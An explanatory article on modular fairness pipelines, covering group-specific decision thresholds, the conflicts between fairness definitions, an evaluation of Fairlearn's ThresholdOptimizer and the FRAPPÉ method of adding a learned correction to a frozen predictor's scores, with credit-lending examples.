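# Modular Fairness Pipelines: Training a Predictor First and Correcting It for Fairness Afterwards

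## What a two-stage fairness pipeline is

A two-stage, or modular, fairness pipeline is a way to build an automated decision system that treats demographic groups more equally. A sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, defines the groups. Developers first train a model, called the base predictor, to predict some outcome as accurately as possible without considering groups. They then freeze it and fit a second component, called the fairness module, which is usually much smaller and changes the base predictor's outputs to reduce a disparity between groups. The main alternative is to train a single model for accuracy and fairness at the same time.

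In credit scoring, one organisation often trains the predictor and another has to correct it for fairness. A FICO score is a number between 300 and 850 that estimates how likely a person is to repay debts. The formula is proprietary, so lenders buy the scores, and they commonly require at least 620 for a prime-rate loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, examined the effect of this cutoff using 301,536 scores from 2003 and records of who then fell at least 90 days behind on any account. The cutoff corresponds to a non-default rate of 82%, but black applicants who would have repaid qualified much less often than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. The lender, which deploys the score, therefore has to correct this gap without retraining the model, because the model belongs to the vendor.

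Suppose an applicant goes through a corrected version of this system. The base predictor takes her payment history, number of accounts and how much of her credit she uses, and produces a score of 605. Without a second stage, the lender would turn her down because her score is below the threshold of 620. The fairness module takes the score and, depending on its design, either her group or the rest of her file, and returns a correction of, say, 20 points. Her corrected score of 625 is above the threshold, so she gets the loan. The base predictor itself hasn't changed. Some modules move the threshold for her group instead of correcting the score, which has the same effect for a single applicant.

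A module is attribute-aware if it receives the applicant's sensitive attribute when the lender makes the decision, and attribute-blind if it does not. The distinction matters because lenders often cannot ask for an applicant's ethnicity before scoring her.

### Why an accurate predictor makes unequal errors

Differences in base rates, meaning the share of each group that would repay, are enough to create this gap, even if no one puts prejudice into the base predictor.

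Suppose a credit score has only two values, 0.8 and 0.4, and is calibrated in both groups, so that 80% of people who score 0.8 repay and 40% of those who score 0.4 do. A lender that wants to make as few mistakes as possible approves everyone above 0.5. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 have the high score in group 1 and 40 have it in group 2. In group 1, 72 people would repay and the lender approves 64 of them, or 89%. In group 2, 56 would repay and the lender approves 32 of them, or 57%. Creditworthy applicants in group 2 are much less likely to be approved, even though the score means the same thing and the cutoff is the same in both groups.

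The chapter *Classification*, from the online textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that training for accuracy tends to produce calibration within each group, even when calibration is not an explicit goal, provided group membership can be inferred from the features. In its example, a standard random forest trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. However, when base rates differ between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates.

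A second cause is that the score may be worse at telling good risks from bad in some groups. Hardt and his co-authors found this in the FICO data, where the score separated defaulters from non-defaulters most accurately among white applicants. A small group contributes little to average accuracy, so a developer who optimises the average has little reason to improve the score for that group.

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not solve either problem, because other features combined usually carry the same information. In the textbook's example, visiting pinterest.com correlates only weakly with being female in the United States, but a browsing history with many such weak signals can predict gender quite well.

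### Three definitions of equal treatment

To correct a gap, the lender has to say which gap. Write $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, $\hat Y=1$ for an approval, and $A$ for the group. Statistical parity (also "demographic parity") requires the same approval rate in each group:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=2)$$

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and requires that the lender approve the same share of them in each group. That share is the true positive rate:

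$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=1)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=2)$$

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, so that false positive rates match as well:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=1)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=2)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The three definitions lead to quite different lending in the invented example. Each of the last three rows below gives the policy that satisfies that row's definition with the fewest expected mistakes, assuming the lender may use group membership and choose at random among people with the same score.

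| Lender's rule | Approved (group 1 / group 2) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Wrong decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 80% / 40% | 89% / 57% | 57% / 18% | 56 |
| Statistical parity | 80% / 80% | 89% / 86% | 57% / 73% | 64 |
| Equal opportunity | 80% / 84% | 89% / 89% | 57% / 79% | 65 |
| Equalized odds | 65% / 61% | 72% / 72% | 46% / 46% | 69 |

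Equal opportunity leaves decisions for group 1 unchanged and approves more low scorers in group 2, many of whom default. Equalized odds does not allow this, so the lender also rejects some good applicants in group 1 to equalize the rates. How the criteria rank by cost depends on the data. Using the FICO scores, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%.

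They objected to statistical parity partly because of this cost and partly on conceptual grounds. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And where base rates differ, statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both permit the perfect predictor, but they treat the recorded outcome as the measure of who deserved approval. If that record reflects earlier injustice, equalizing error rates against it does little good. Critics also object that forcing error rates to match can make predictions for some group worse than they need to be. The textbook's reply is that unequal error rates concentrate the harm from mistakes on particular people, often those already at a disadvantage, and that reporting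 the rates gives decision makers a reason to improve them.

A point of notation causes regular confusion. Some papers measure equal opportunity by false positive rates. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness* (2019), which describes a training penalty named MinDiff, does so because a positive decision in its setting harms the person: the system flags a comment as abusive or rejects a loan. It reports the gap

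$$\text{FPR gap}=\left|\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=1)-\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=2)\right|$$

In lending, if "positive" means "predicted to default", a false positive is a good borrower whom the lender turns away, so requiring equal false positive rates is the same as requiring equal approval rates among good borrowers.

### Why the definitions conflict

When base rates differ between groups, no useful system can satisfy more than one of calibration, equalized odds and statistical parity at once.

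Let $p$ be a group's base rate. Its approval rate is $\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their approval rates differ by $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(p_1-p_2)$. If the base rates are unequal, this difference is zero only when the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, which makes the score worthless. Statistical parity is also incompatible with calibration when base rates differ. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the scores cannot have the same distribution in both groups, as statistical parity requires.

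The best-known conflict is between calibration and equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved it for scores, replacing equal error rates with the requirement that people with the same outcome get the same average score in each group. Call that average $m_1$ for people who repay and $m_0$ for people who do not, and let $p$ be the share of a group who repay. Calibration then gives $p=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$ in each group, or $p\,(1-m_1)=(1-p)\,m_0$. If $p$ differs between groups, this can hold in both only if $m_1=1$ and $m_0=0$, which is perfect prediction. They also showed that a score can roughly meet all the conditions only if base rates are roughly equal or prediction is roughly perfect.

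The background was a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that its errors fell more heavily on black defendants, while defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for black and white defendants. Both can be true. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally well calibrated for both cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

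The theorem constrains a score or a decision taken alone, so a lender with a two-stage pipeline can keep a calibrated score and still use it to make decisions with equal error rates, as in the last row of the table. If the lender instead changes the score itself to satisfy equalized odds, it cannot expect a 0.7 to still mean 70% in both groups.

### Data, training or outputs

Researchers sort the remedies by the point at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling cases near the decision boundary or giving some groups more weight, and then trains an ordinary model on the result. In-processing changes the training itself. Typically the developer adds a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises,

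$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{fairness penalty},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ buys less disparity at the price of more error. Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model, and the fairness module of a two-stage pipeline belongs here. In the description that Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gave of post-processing, it requires only the predictions and the sensitive attribute.

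The usual view is that in-processing gets the best results and post-processing is the convenient option. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) still takes roughly this view. It says that in-processing typically reaches the best balance of accuracy and fairness but depends on the type of model, while post-processing suits systems already in use but may make their outputs worse. Even Hardt and his co-authors, who made the best-known case for post-processing, advised lenders to look for better features and more data first.

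Research effort has followed that view. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for learning a correction and adding it to the score, cites a survey of 341 approaches, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The survey counted 212 publications with in-processing, 123 with pre-processing and only 56 with post-processing, including 70 that combined types and so appear more than once. It covers only classification of tabular data and stops in July 2022, so it has little bearing on language models. Post-processing was proposed as early as 1971, when the psychometrician Robert Thorndike, writing about fairness in testing, suggested a step to bring each group's rate of positive predictions into line with its rate of positive outcomes.

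### Reading a trade-off curve

Reducing disparity usually lowers accuracy, so one measurement of each method's disparity and error is a poor way to compare two methods. One may look fairer only because its developer chose a larger $\lambda$. Researchers therefore train each method at many values of $\lambda$ and plot prediction error against disparity. A method's trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the lowest error it reaches at each level of disparity.

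The invented lender has such a curve for equal opportunity. With one cutoff, the gap is 32 percentage points and the error rate is 28%. Approving about 22 of the 60 low scorers in group 2 halves the gap and raises the error rate to about 30%. Approving about 44 of them closes the gap and raises the error rate to about 32%. The lender can also choose any point in between, but the curve doesn't determine which point is best.

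When disparity is on the horizontal axis and error is on the vertical axis, a curve nearer the bottom left corner is better. If one method's curve lies below another's throughout, it makes fewer errors at every level of disparity. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much disparity the user will accept. Ţifrea and colleagues include a very crude method for comparison, which keeps the base predictor's decision with probability $p$ and otherwise gives the favourable outcome regardless of the case. Lowering $p$ to zero removes all disparity because everyone then gets the same outcome, so low disparity is not much of an achievement unless a method also makes fewer errors than this one at the same disparity. Some methods, including group thresholds in their original form, yield only a single point, and we can only check which side of a rival's curve it falls on.

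### What the split is supposed to buy

The conveniences of a two-stage pipeline may decide the choice between it and in-processing if their curves are close. They would matter only to people with no other choice if the two-stage curve were always much worse. The FRAPPÉ paper's case for post-processing rests on four of these conveniences.

First, fitting a small module should take less computation than retraining a large predictor, and the difference grows with every extra value of $\lambda$ that the developer wants to try. Second, in-processing requires control over the training objective and access to the training data, and a lender that bought its score, or a company using a platform that trains models automatically, often has neither. Third, the split should make later changes easier. An organisation that moves from statistical parity to equal opportunity, or adds age to the attributes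 it monitors, would refit the module and keep the predictor, whereas with in-processing it would have to retrain the predictor. Finally, the module should work with any model that outputs a score. Many in-processing penalties, including MinDiff, rely on gradient-based training and so cannot be applied directly to a random forest, but a module that uses only the forest's scores does not have this restriction.

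## Correcting decisions with a separate threshold for each group

The simplest fairness module is a list of cutoffs, one per group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose them so that decisions satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds with the fewest errors. To fit the module, a lender needs the score, group and eventual outcome for a set of past applicants. Counts of how many people at each score in each group repaid are enough, so whoever holds the records can fit the module without sharing individual files. The module is attribute-aware, which may be unlawful in some settings.

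The method also works if the vendor supplies only a yes or a no. With two groups, the module then consists of four probabilities of approving an applicant, one for each combination of group and vendor answer. A score usually allows better decisions because it carries more information.

### Choosing the cutoffs

Take two groups of 1,000 past applicants, with calibrated scores that have only three values.

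| Score | Group A: people | Group A: repaid | Group B: people | Group B: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 1,000 | 330 |

A lender that accepts only the 0.8 band approves 400 of the 540 repayers in group A, a true positive rate of 74.1%, but 160 of the 330 in group B, or 48.5%. The false positive rates are 21.7% for group A and 6.0% for group B. Across both groups, 77.5% of decisions are correct.

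To reach equal opportunity, the method tries different targets for the true positive rate. For each target, it finds the cutoff that achieves that rate in each group and adds up the errors. Hardt and colleagues showed that the total error is a convex function of the target, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and a search that discards a third of the remaining range at each step quickly finds the best target.

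The best target for the true positive rate here is 74.1%, which group A already has. Lowering A's rate by one percentage point would cause about four extra mistakes, because the lender would reject people with an 80% chance of repaying. Raising B's rate by one point causes fewer than two. The lender therefore leaves A's decisions unchanged and accepts about 70% of B's 0.4 band, or 211 people, of whom about 84 repay and 127 default. This equalizes the true positive rates but lowers accuracy to 75.4%. B's false positive rate, which equal opportunity does not limit, rises from 6.0% to 24.9%, slightly above A's 21.7%.

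The lender has to draw lots to accept 70% of the 300 people in the 0.4 band because the score is coarse and gives them all the same value. A FICO score has hundreds of possible values, so a cutoff can fall almost exactly where the lender needs it. Hardt and colleagues showed that, for a continuous score, one fixed cutoff per group is always enough for equal opportunity.

### Why equalized odds can need a lottery

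For equalized odds, even a continuous score may not be enough. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cutoff. Fixed cutoffs satisfy equalized odds only where the groups' curves meet, which may be only at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

If the lender chooses at random between two cutoffs for each applicant in a group, the group's rates fall on the straight line between the two points. A group can therefore reach any point in the convex hull of its curve, which is the area inside a string stretched around it. The lender picks the best point that lies in every group's hull. At each false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve limits how well the lender can do, so the score is only as useful as it is for the group it predicts worst.

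In the example, the best shared point has a true positive rate of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 27.1%. The lender reaches this point by accepting 14% of A's 0.4 band and 79% of B's, and accuracy falls to 74.7%.

Where one group's curve lies wholly above another's, the lender has to deliberately make worse decisions for the better-predicted group. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, implements Hardt and colleagues' method as ThresholdOptimizer. Its user guide uses the module to predict which diabetes patients will return to hospital, with equalized odds across racial categories. For 44.5% of Asian patients, picked at random, the module ignores the score and randomly predicts "readmitted" with a probability of 51.1%. The share of white patients whose scores are ignored is 7.1%.

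Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that one group loses and nobody gains. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects that many fairness measures count it as an improvement, although the field aims to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups. Hardt and colleagues defend the correction on the grounds that it moves the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the lender, which then has an incentive to invest in a better score. This argument is weaker when the lender buys its score and can't improve it. Applicants also bear part of the burden, since in the FICO data equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid.

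A lottery also means that two identical applicants can get different answers. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes giving each person whichever decision the randomised rule made most likely, accepting some loss of accuracy or a mild breach of the constraint. But the breach can be larger. In the equal opportunity example, the lender would accept B's whole 0.4 band, and B's true positive rate would overshoot to 84.8%. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoid lotteries in their *OxonFair* toolkit by searching over combinations of fixed cutoffs, one per group, though they acknowledge that randomised cutoffs give a better trade-off.

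### Allowing some disparity to remain

Exact equality is often more than a lender wants to pay for. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, turned the choice of cutoffs into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly, with a tolerance $r$ for the remaining gap. Let $x_s$ and $y_s$ be the false and true positive rates of group $s$, let $N_s$ and $P_s$ be its numbers of defaulters and repayers, and let $D_s$ be the hull of its ROC curve. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the program is

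$$\min \sum_s \big[N_s x_s + P_s(1-y_s)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (x_s,y_s)\in D_s,\qquad |x_s-x_t|\le r,\qquad |y_s-y_t|\le r \quad\text{for all groups } s,t.$$

The sum is the expected number of mistakes and is linear in the rates. Each hull is a polygon, so linear inequalities describe it. The solution is one point per group, which the module converts into a cutoff or a mixture of cutoffs. Setting $r=0$ requires exact equalized odds, and setting $r=1$ removes the constraint. Cruz and Hardt released the method as a Python package, error-parity. According to its *Overview*, the package also handles equal opportunity and statistical parity, and can repeat the calculation over many tolerances. Repeating it gives a trade-off curve instead of a single point, which let Cruz and Hardt compare group thresholds with other methods at equal disparity.

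In the worked example, a tolerance of five percentage points recovers more than a third of the accuracy that exact equalized odds gives up:

| Rule | Share of 0.4 band accepted (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 0.8 band | 0% / 0% | 74.1% / 48.5% | 21.7% / 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 0% / 70% | 74.1% / 74.1% | 21.7% / 24.9% | 75.4% |
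| Equalized odds, exact | 14% / 79% | 77.1% / 77.1% | 27.1% / 27.1% | 74.7% |
| Equalized odds, within 5 points | 0% / 57% | 74.1% / 69.1% | 21.7% / 21.2% | 75.8% |

Group A no longer needs a lottery, and group B needs one only because its scores are tied. Cruz and Hardt give a similar example with finer scores, where a tolerance of 0.05 removes the need for randomisation.

*Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) proves that a cutoff need not move steadily in one direction as the lender loosens the constraint, either when the score is imperfect or when the lender insists on fixed cutoffs. An applicant could be accepted under a strict tolerance, rejected under a looser one, and accepted again under one looser still. A lender that adjusts its tolerance every year may find these reversals hard to explain.

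Fairlearn added a tolerance setting in version 0.13.0, but not for equalized odds, where exact equality costs the most.

### A test on eight prediction tasks

The calculations so far assume that the lender knows each group's true rates. Hardt and colleagues stated this assumption and set sampling error aside. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer with off-the-shelf settings on real samples from eight tasks, including reoffending (the COMPAS data), income, bar exam results, consumer and farm loans, use of healthcare and school marks. Narla used two or three standard models with default settings for each task, which gave 21 combinations of model and task. The main measure was the statistical parity gap, the difference between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions among the groups.

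The module narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. The best results came from the bar exam data, where a logistic regression's gap fell from 0.329 to 0.011. The eight tasks include two differently prepared versions of that dataset, which together supply five of the 14 cases that started above 0.2. If we count only one version, the module narrowed the gap in 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 cases, depending on the version.

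Narla found that each of the five failures among the cases with the most to correct reverses under one of two checks. One check leaves out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and the other fits the cutoffs on records that the model did not train on. Without these reversals, the failures would count seriously against the method.

| Failed case | Gap before and after, original design | Check | Gap before and after, with the check |
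|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | Group size | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | Group size | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | Group size | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | Group size | 0.302 → 0.078 |
| School marks, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | Held-out cutoffs | 0.235 → 0.007 |

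### Why small groups mislead

The COMPAS test data contained 1,235 people, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A group of one has a positive rate of either 0% or 100%, so its rate is almost always the highest or lowest of those used to calculate the gap. A rate based on seven people is not much more reliable. If a model gives positive predictions to exactly half of every group in the long run, the observed rate in a sample of seven will still miss 50% by about 16 points on average, and that error will count as disparity in an audit.

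Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects all the usual summaries of group differences, including the gap between highest and lowest that Fairlearn reports. Random noise pushes groups apart more than it pulls them together, so the measured disparity is too large on average. For the variance between $K$ groups, they derived the size of the error:

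$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of group $k$'s rate, which is large when the group is small. The proposed remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. On a standard income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after this correction.

They also objected to the simpler remedy of dropping small groups, because the people it removes from the audit may already be marginalised. Narla's check drops only eight people from the COMPAS test data, but they include everyone in two racial groups. The check shows that the module works for the larger groups, but not whether it treats those eight people fairly.

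Small groups also make the cutoffs unreliable, since a few unusual applicants can shift them a long way. To handle this, the algorithm in *FaiREE* (2022) first lists the cutoffs that, given the sample size, will keep the disparity below a chosen bound with high probability. It then picks the one with the fewest expected errors.

### Why cutoffs fitted on training data mislead

Narla's original design fitted the cutoffs on the same records that had trained the model, as Fairlearn's own examples do. A random forest can nearly memorise its training records, and on the school marks it classified every one correctly. Its true positive rate on those records was therefore 100% in every group, so equal opportunity appeared to hold without any correction. Under statistical parity the lender moves the cutoffs, but it places them among scores that are mostly close to 0 or 1. New cases have more scores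 in the middle, so the same cutoffs select a very different share of each group than they did on the training records.

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, says never to tune a cutoff on the data used to train the classifier. In-processing has the same weakness, because it enforces fairness on the training data and the result may not hold on new data. Delaney and colleagues used one of Fairlearn's in-processing methods to train a model on heart attack data under equal opportunity. The gap between groups was zero on the training data but 11.8% on new records. Choosing cutoffs on separate data reduced the gap on new records to 2.9% and lowered accuracy from 89% to 87%. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for a range of in-processing methods, and it was worst where training data was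 scarce.

Holding records back leaves fewer for training the model. Narla repeated the school and healthcare tasks with a quarter of the training records set aside for the cutoffs. The random forests improved greatly, but for logistic regression and gradient boosting the gap narrowed less than before in all four cases. Those models memorise less, so they had less to gain from setting the cutoffs on separate records.

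### How strong the evidence of harm is

The three cases where the module widened a small gap are weaker evidence than they would seem from the count alone. For consumer loans with logistic regression, the gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two cases come from the farm loan data, where the groups are types of business, not people. The gaps there rose from 0.005 to 0.016 and from 0.009 to 0.031. All three gaps stayed well below 0.1, a common rule-of-thumb limit.

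Narla's comparison also changed two things at once, adding a fairness constraint and changing how cutoffs were chosen. The original models used the standard cutoff, while ThresholdOptimizer chose cutoffs to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the rates of correct decisions among positives and among negatives. When defaults are rare, this flags many more borrowers. On the farm loans, gradient boosting went from predicting default for about 2% of businesses to predicting it for 16% to 19%, depending on the type of business. A gap measured in percentage points can grow when every rate rises that much, even though the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity. On the consumer loans, predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, twice the actual default rate. A comparison with an unconstrained model that also maximises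 balanced accuracy would separate the two effects, but Narla did not run one. The same problem affects the study's figures for lost accuracy.

Narla's advice to measure the gap before deciding whether to correct it is sensible anyway, because a module with little to correct can still add errors and randomness.

### Random seeds and monitoring

Identical runs gave different results even though Narla had fixed every model's random seed. ThresholdOptimizer also draws random numbers when it makes predictions, and by default their seed is not set. Passing a seed to all 22 prediction calls solved the problem.

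A fixed seed suits an experiment better than a live system. If a lender processes applicants one at a time and reuses the same seed for each one, every applicant gets the same draw, so the decisions are no longer randomized and the groups' rates no longer match. Deriving each draw from the application number would avoid this and still give an applicant the same answer if the lender ran her file twice.

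Cutoffs can also go out of date as applicants change. Narla therefore added a drift monitor based on CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard technique for detecting small, lasting changes. At each check, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 (the 0.1 rule of thumb plus a small margin) to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A gap of 0.15 would have to last for three checks to trigger an alert.

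Narla tested the monitor on a simulated shift that moved each gap 60% of the way back to its original size. Of the 21 combinations, the monitor flagged nine within two checks of launch, because the module had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five more combinations seven or eight checks into the shift and never flagged the remaining seven. Because the simulation set the size of each shift in advance, it tests the alarm but doesn't estimate how quickly real systems drift. Small groups can also distort the monitor's results. One of the nine early alerts was for gradient boosting on the income data, where the gap was 0.373 with every group included but only 0.078 among groups of at least 30 people.

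## Learning a correction that is added to the score

Group thresholds are attribute-aware, and they suit only a few definitions of fairness. FRAPPÉ, the method of Ţifrea and colleagues, avoids both limits. Its fairness module is a function $T$ of the applicant's features, and the lender adds its output to the base predictor's score:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)$$

$x$ stands for everything in the applicant's file. In classification, the correction is added to the logit before it is converted to a probability. The developer needs group labels to fit $T$, but the lender can apply it without them. FRAPPÉ can turn almost any in-processing method into a fairness module by reusing its fairness penalty.

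### Why the module can do without the labels

For linear regression, where the score is a weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ of the features, the in-processing objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_i(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}(\theta),$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded outcome. The first term keeps the scores close to the outcomes. A fairness module instead has to stay close to the base predictor, which seems a poorer target because the base predictor makes mistakes. For linear regression, though, the two targets lead to the same model.

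Let $\theta_b$ be the base predictor's weights, which minimise the first term alone. If the base predictor's errors were still correlated with some feature, changing that feature's weight slightly would reduce them. At the minimum, therefore, $\sum_i x_i(\theta_b^\top x_i-y_i)=0$. This makes the cross term vanish when we expand the square:

$$\sum_i(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)^2=\sum_i(\theta^\top x_i-\theta_b^\top x_i)^2+\sum_i(\theta_b^\top x_i-y_i)^2$$

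The last sum is the base predictor's error, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so minimising the distance to the labels gives the same $\theta$ as minimising the distance to the base predictor's scores. This remains true if we add the same fairness penalty to both. The module's weights are $\theta-\theta_b$, so $T(x)=(\theta-\theta_b)^\top x$.

Ţifrea and colleagues extend this to generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. These models pass a weighted sum of the features through a fixed function. Squared distance no longer works for all of them, so the proof uses a more general measure, the Bregman divergence. For a convex function $F$, it is

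$$D_F(\theta,\theta_b)=F(\theta)-F(\theta_b)-\nabla F(\theta_b)^\top(\theta-\theta_b).$$

The divergence is the height of $F$ above its tangent at $\theta_b$, measured at $\theta$. It is zero when $\theta=\theta_b$ and grows as $\theta$ moves away. For $F(z)=z^2$, it is the squared distance between $\theta$ and $\theta_b$.

The proof requires a prediction loss of the form $F(\theta)-\theta^\top G(x,y)$, with $F$ strictly convex. Squared error and the usual loss for logistic regression both have this form. Since the slope of the average loss is zero at the base predictor's weights, $\nabla F(\theta_b)$ equals the average of $G$ over the training data. Substituting this into the definition gives

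$$D_F(\theta,\theta_b)=\text{average prediction loss}(\theta)+C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. Adding $\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}(\theta)$ to both sides gives the paper's Proposition 3.1: for every $\theta$ and every $\lambda\ge 0$, the post-processing objective equals the in-processing objective plus a constant. Both have the same solutions, so varying $\lambda$ traces the same trade-off curve. The penalty can take any form.

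The other assumptions are harder to meet. The developer must have trained the base predictor to the exact minimum of its loss, and must measure closeness on the same data. The module must also be able to change every weight that in-processing could change.

### A small worked case

Suppose a lender predicts how large a loan, in thousands of dollars, each applicant could repay. The average prediction is 10 for group 1 and 6 for group 2, and the groups are the same size. Some feature reveals the group, so the module can subtract $t$ from every prediction in group 1 and add $t$ to every prediction in group 2. The penalty is the square of the gap between the two averages.

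The average squared change in the predictions is $t^2$ and the new gap is $4-2t$, so the lender minimises

$$t^2+\lambda(4-2t)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $t=8\lambda/(1+4\lambda)$, which leaves a gap of $4/(1+4\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Shift $t$ | New averages (group 1 / group 2) | Remaining gap | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 9 / 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.4 / 7.6 | 0.8 | 2.56 |
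| Infinity | 2 | 8 / 8 | 0 | 4 |

Halving the gap adds 1 to the mean squared correction, and closing the other half adds another 3. If the base predictor is right on average within each group, the mean squared error against the true outcomes rises by the same amounts.

### From the proof to neural networks

For models in general, Ţifrea and colleagues fit the module by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_i d\big(f_{\text{base}}(x_i)+T(x_i),\;f_{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}(f_{\text{base}}+T),$$

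where $d$ measures how far the corrected output is from the original. For regression they use squared error. For classification they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the base predictor gives probability $p$ and the corrected probability is $q$, it equals

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For logistic regression, this is exactly the Bregman divergence in the proposition. The divergence is 0.020 when a probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.070 when it rises from 0.85 to 0.95, so the same change in probability produces a smaller divergence for a borderline applicant.

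The first term contains no outcomes, so it can be computed from unlabelled records. Computing the penalty may still require outcomes, as it does for equal opportunity but not for statistical parity.

The paper acknowledges that applying this objective to neural networks is an extrapolation. A network's score is not a weighted sum of its inputs, and training may stop well short of the best possible weights. The module is also usually far smaller than the network, so it can't reproduce every change that in-processing could make. The case for using the method with neural networks is therefore experimental. In the paper's tests, the method and in-processing had similar trade-off curves.

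### Datasets, models and modules

Ţifrea and colleagues used five main datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | Gender |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Race |
| HSLS | Exam scores of American high-school students | Race |
| ENEM | Humanities scores in a Brazilian school exam | Race |
| Communities and Crime | The amount of violent crime in American cities | An ethnic group's share of the population |

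The base predictors included neural networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The module was either a linear function of the features or a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. With 21 input features, a linear module has 22 parameters, while the three-layer network has about 36,000. The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds and varied $\lambda$ to draw the trade-off curves.

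They took penalties from several in-processing methods, including MinDiff, which penalises a model for differences in score distributions between two sets of data (TensorFlow, *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness*, 2020). To target equal false positive rates, the developer compares the scores of people from each group whose true outcome was negative.

Group thresholds can't be used on the crime data because the sensitive attribute, a population share, is continuous and doesn't divide people into separate groups. For this data, the penalty measures how strongly the score depends on the attribute given the true outcome. Ţifrea and colleagues describe their approach as the first post-processing method for continuous sensitive attributes.

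### Comparison with FairProjection

The strongest earlier method in the comparison was FairProjection, by Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*. It finds the probabilities closest to the base predictor's that satisfy the fairness constraint, by multiplying each base probability by a factor that depends on the constraint. FairProjection can handle several groups and more than two outcomes.

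FairProjection also improved on group thresholds in some of the tests by Alghamdi and colleagues. On HSLS and a 50,000-student sample of ENEM, thresholds for equalized odds left the smallest disparity but lowered accuracy by four percentage points. FairProjection lowered accuracy by less than one point and still reduced the disparity substantially.

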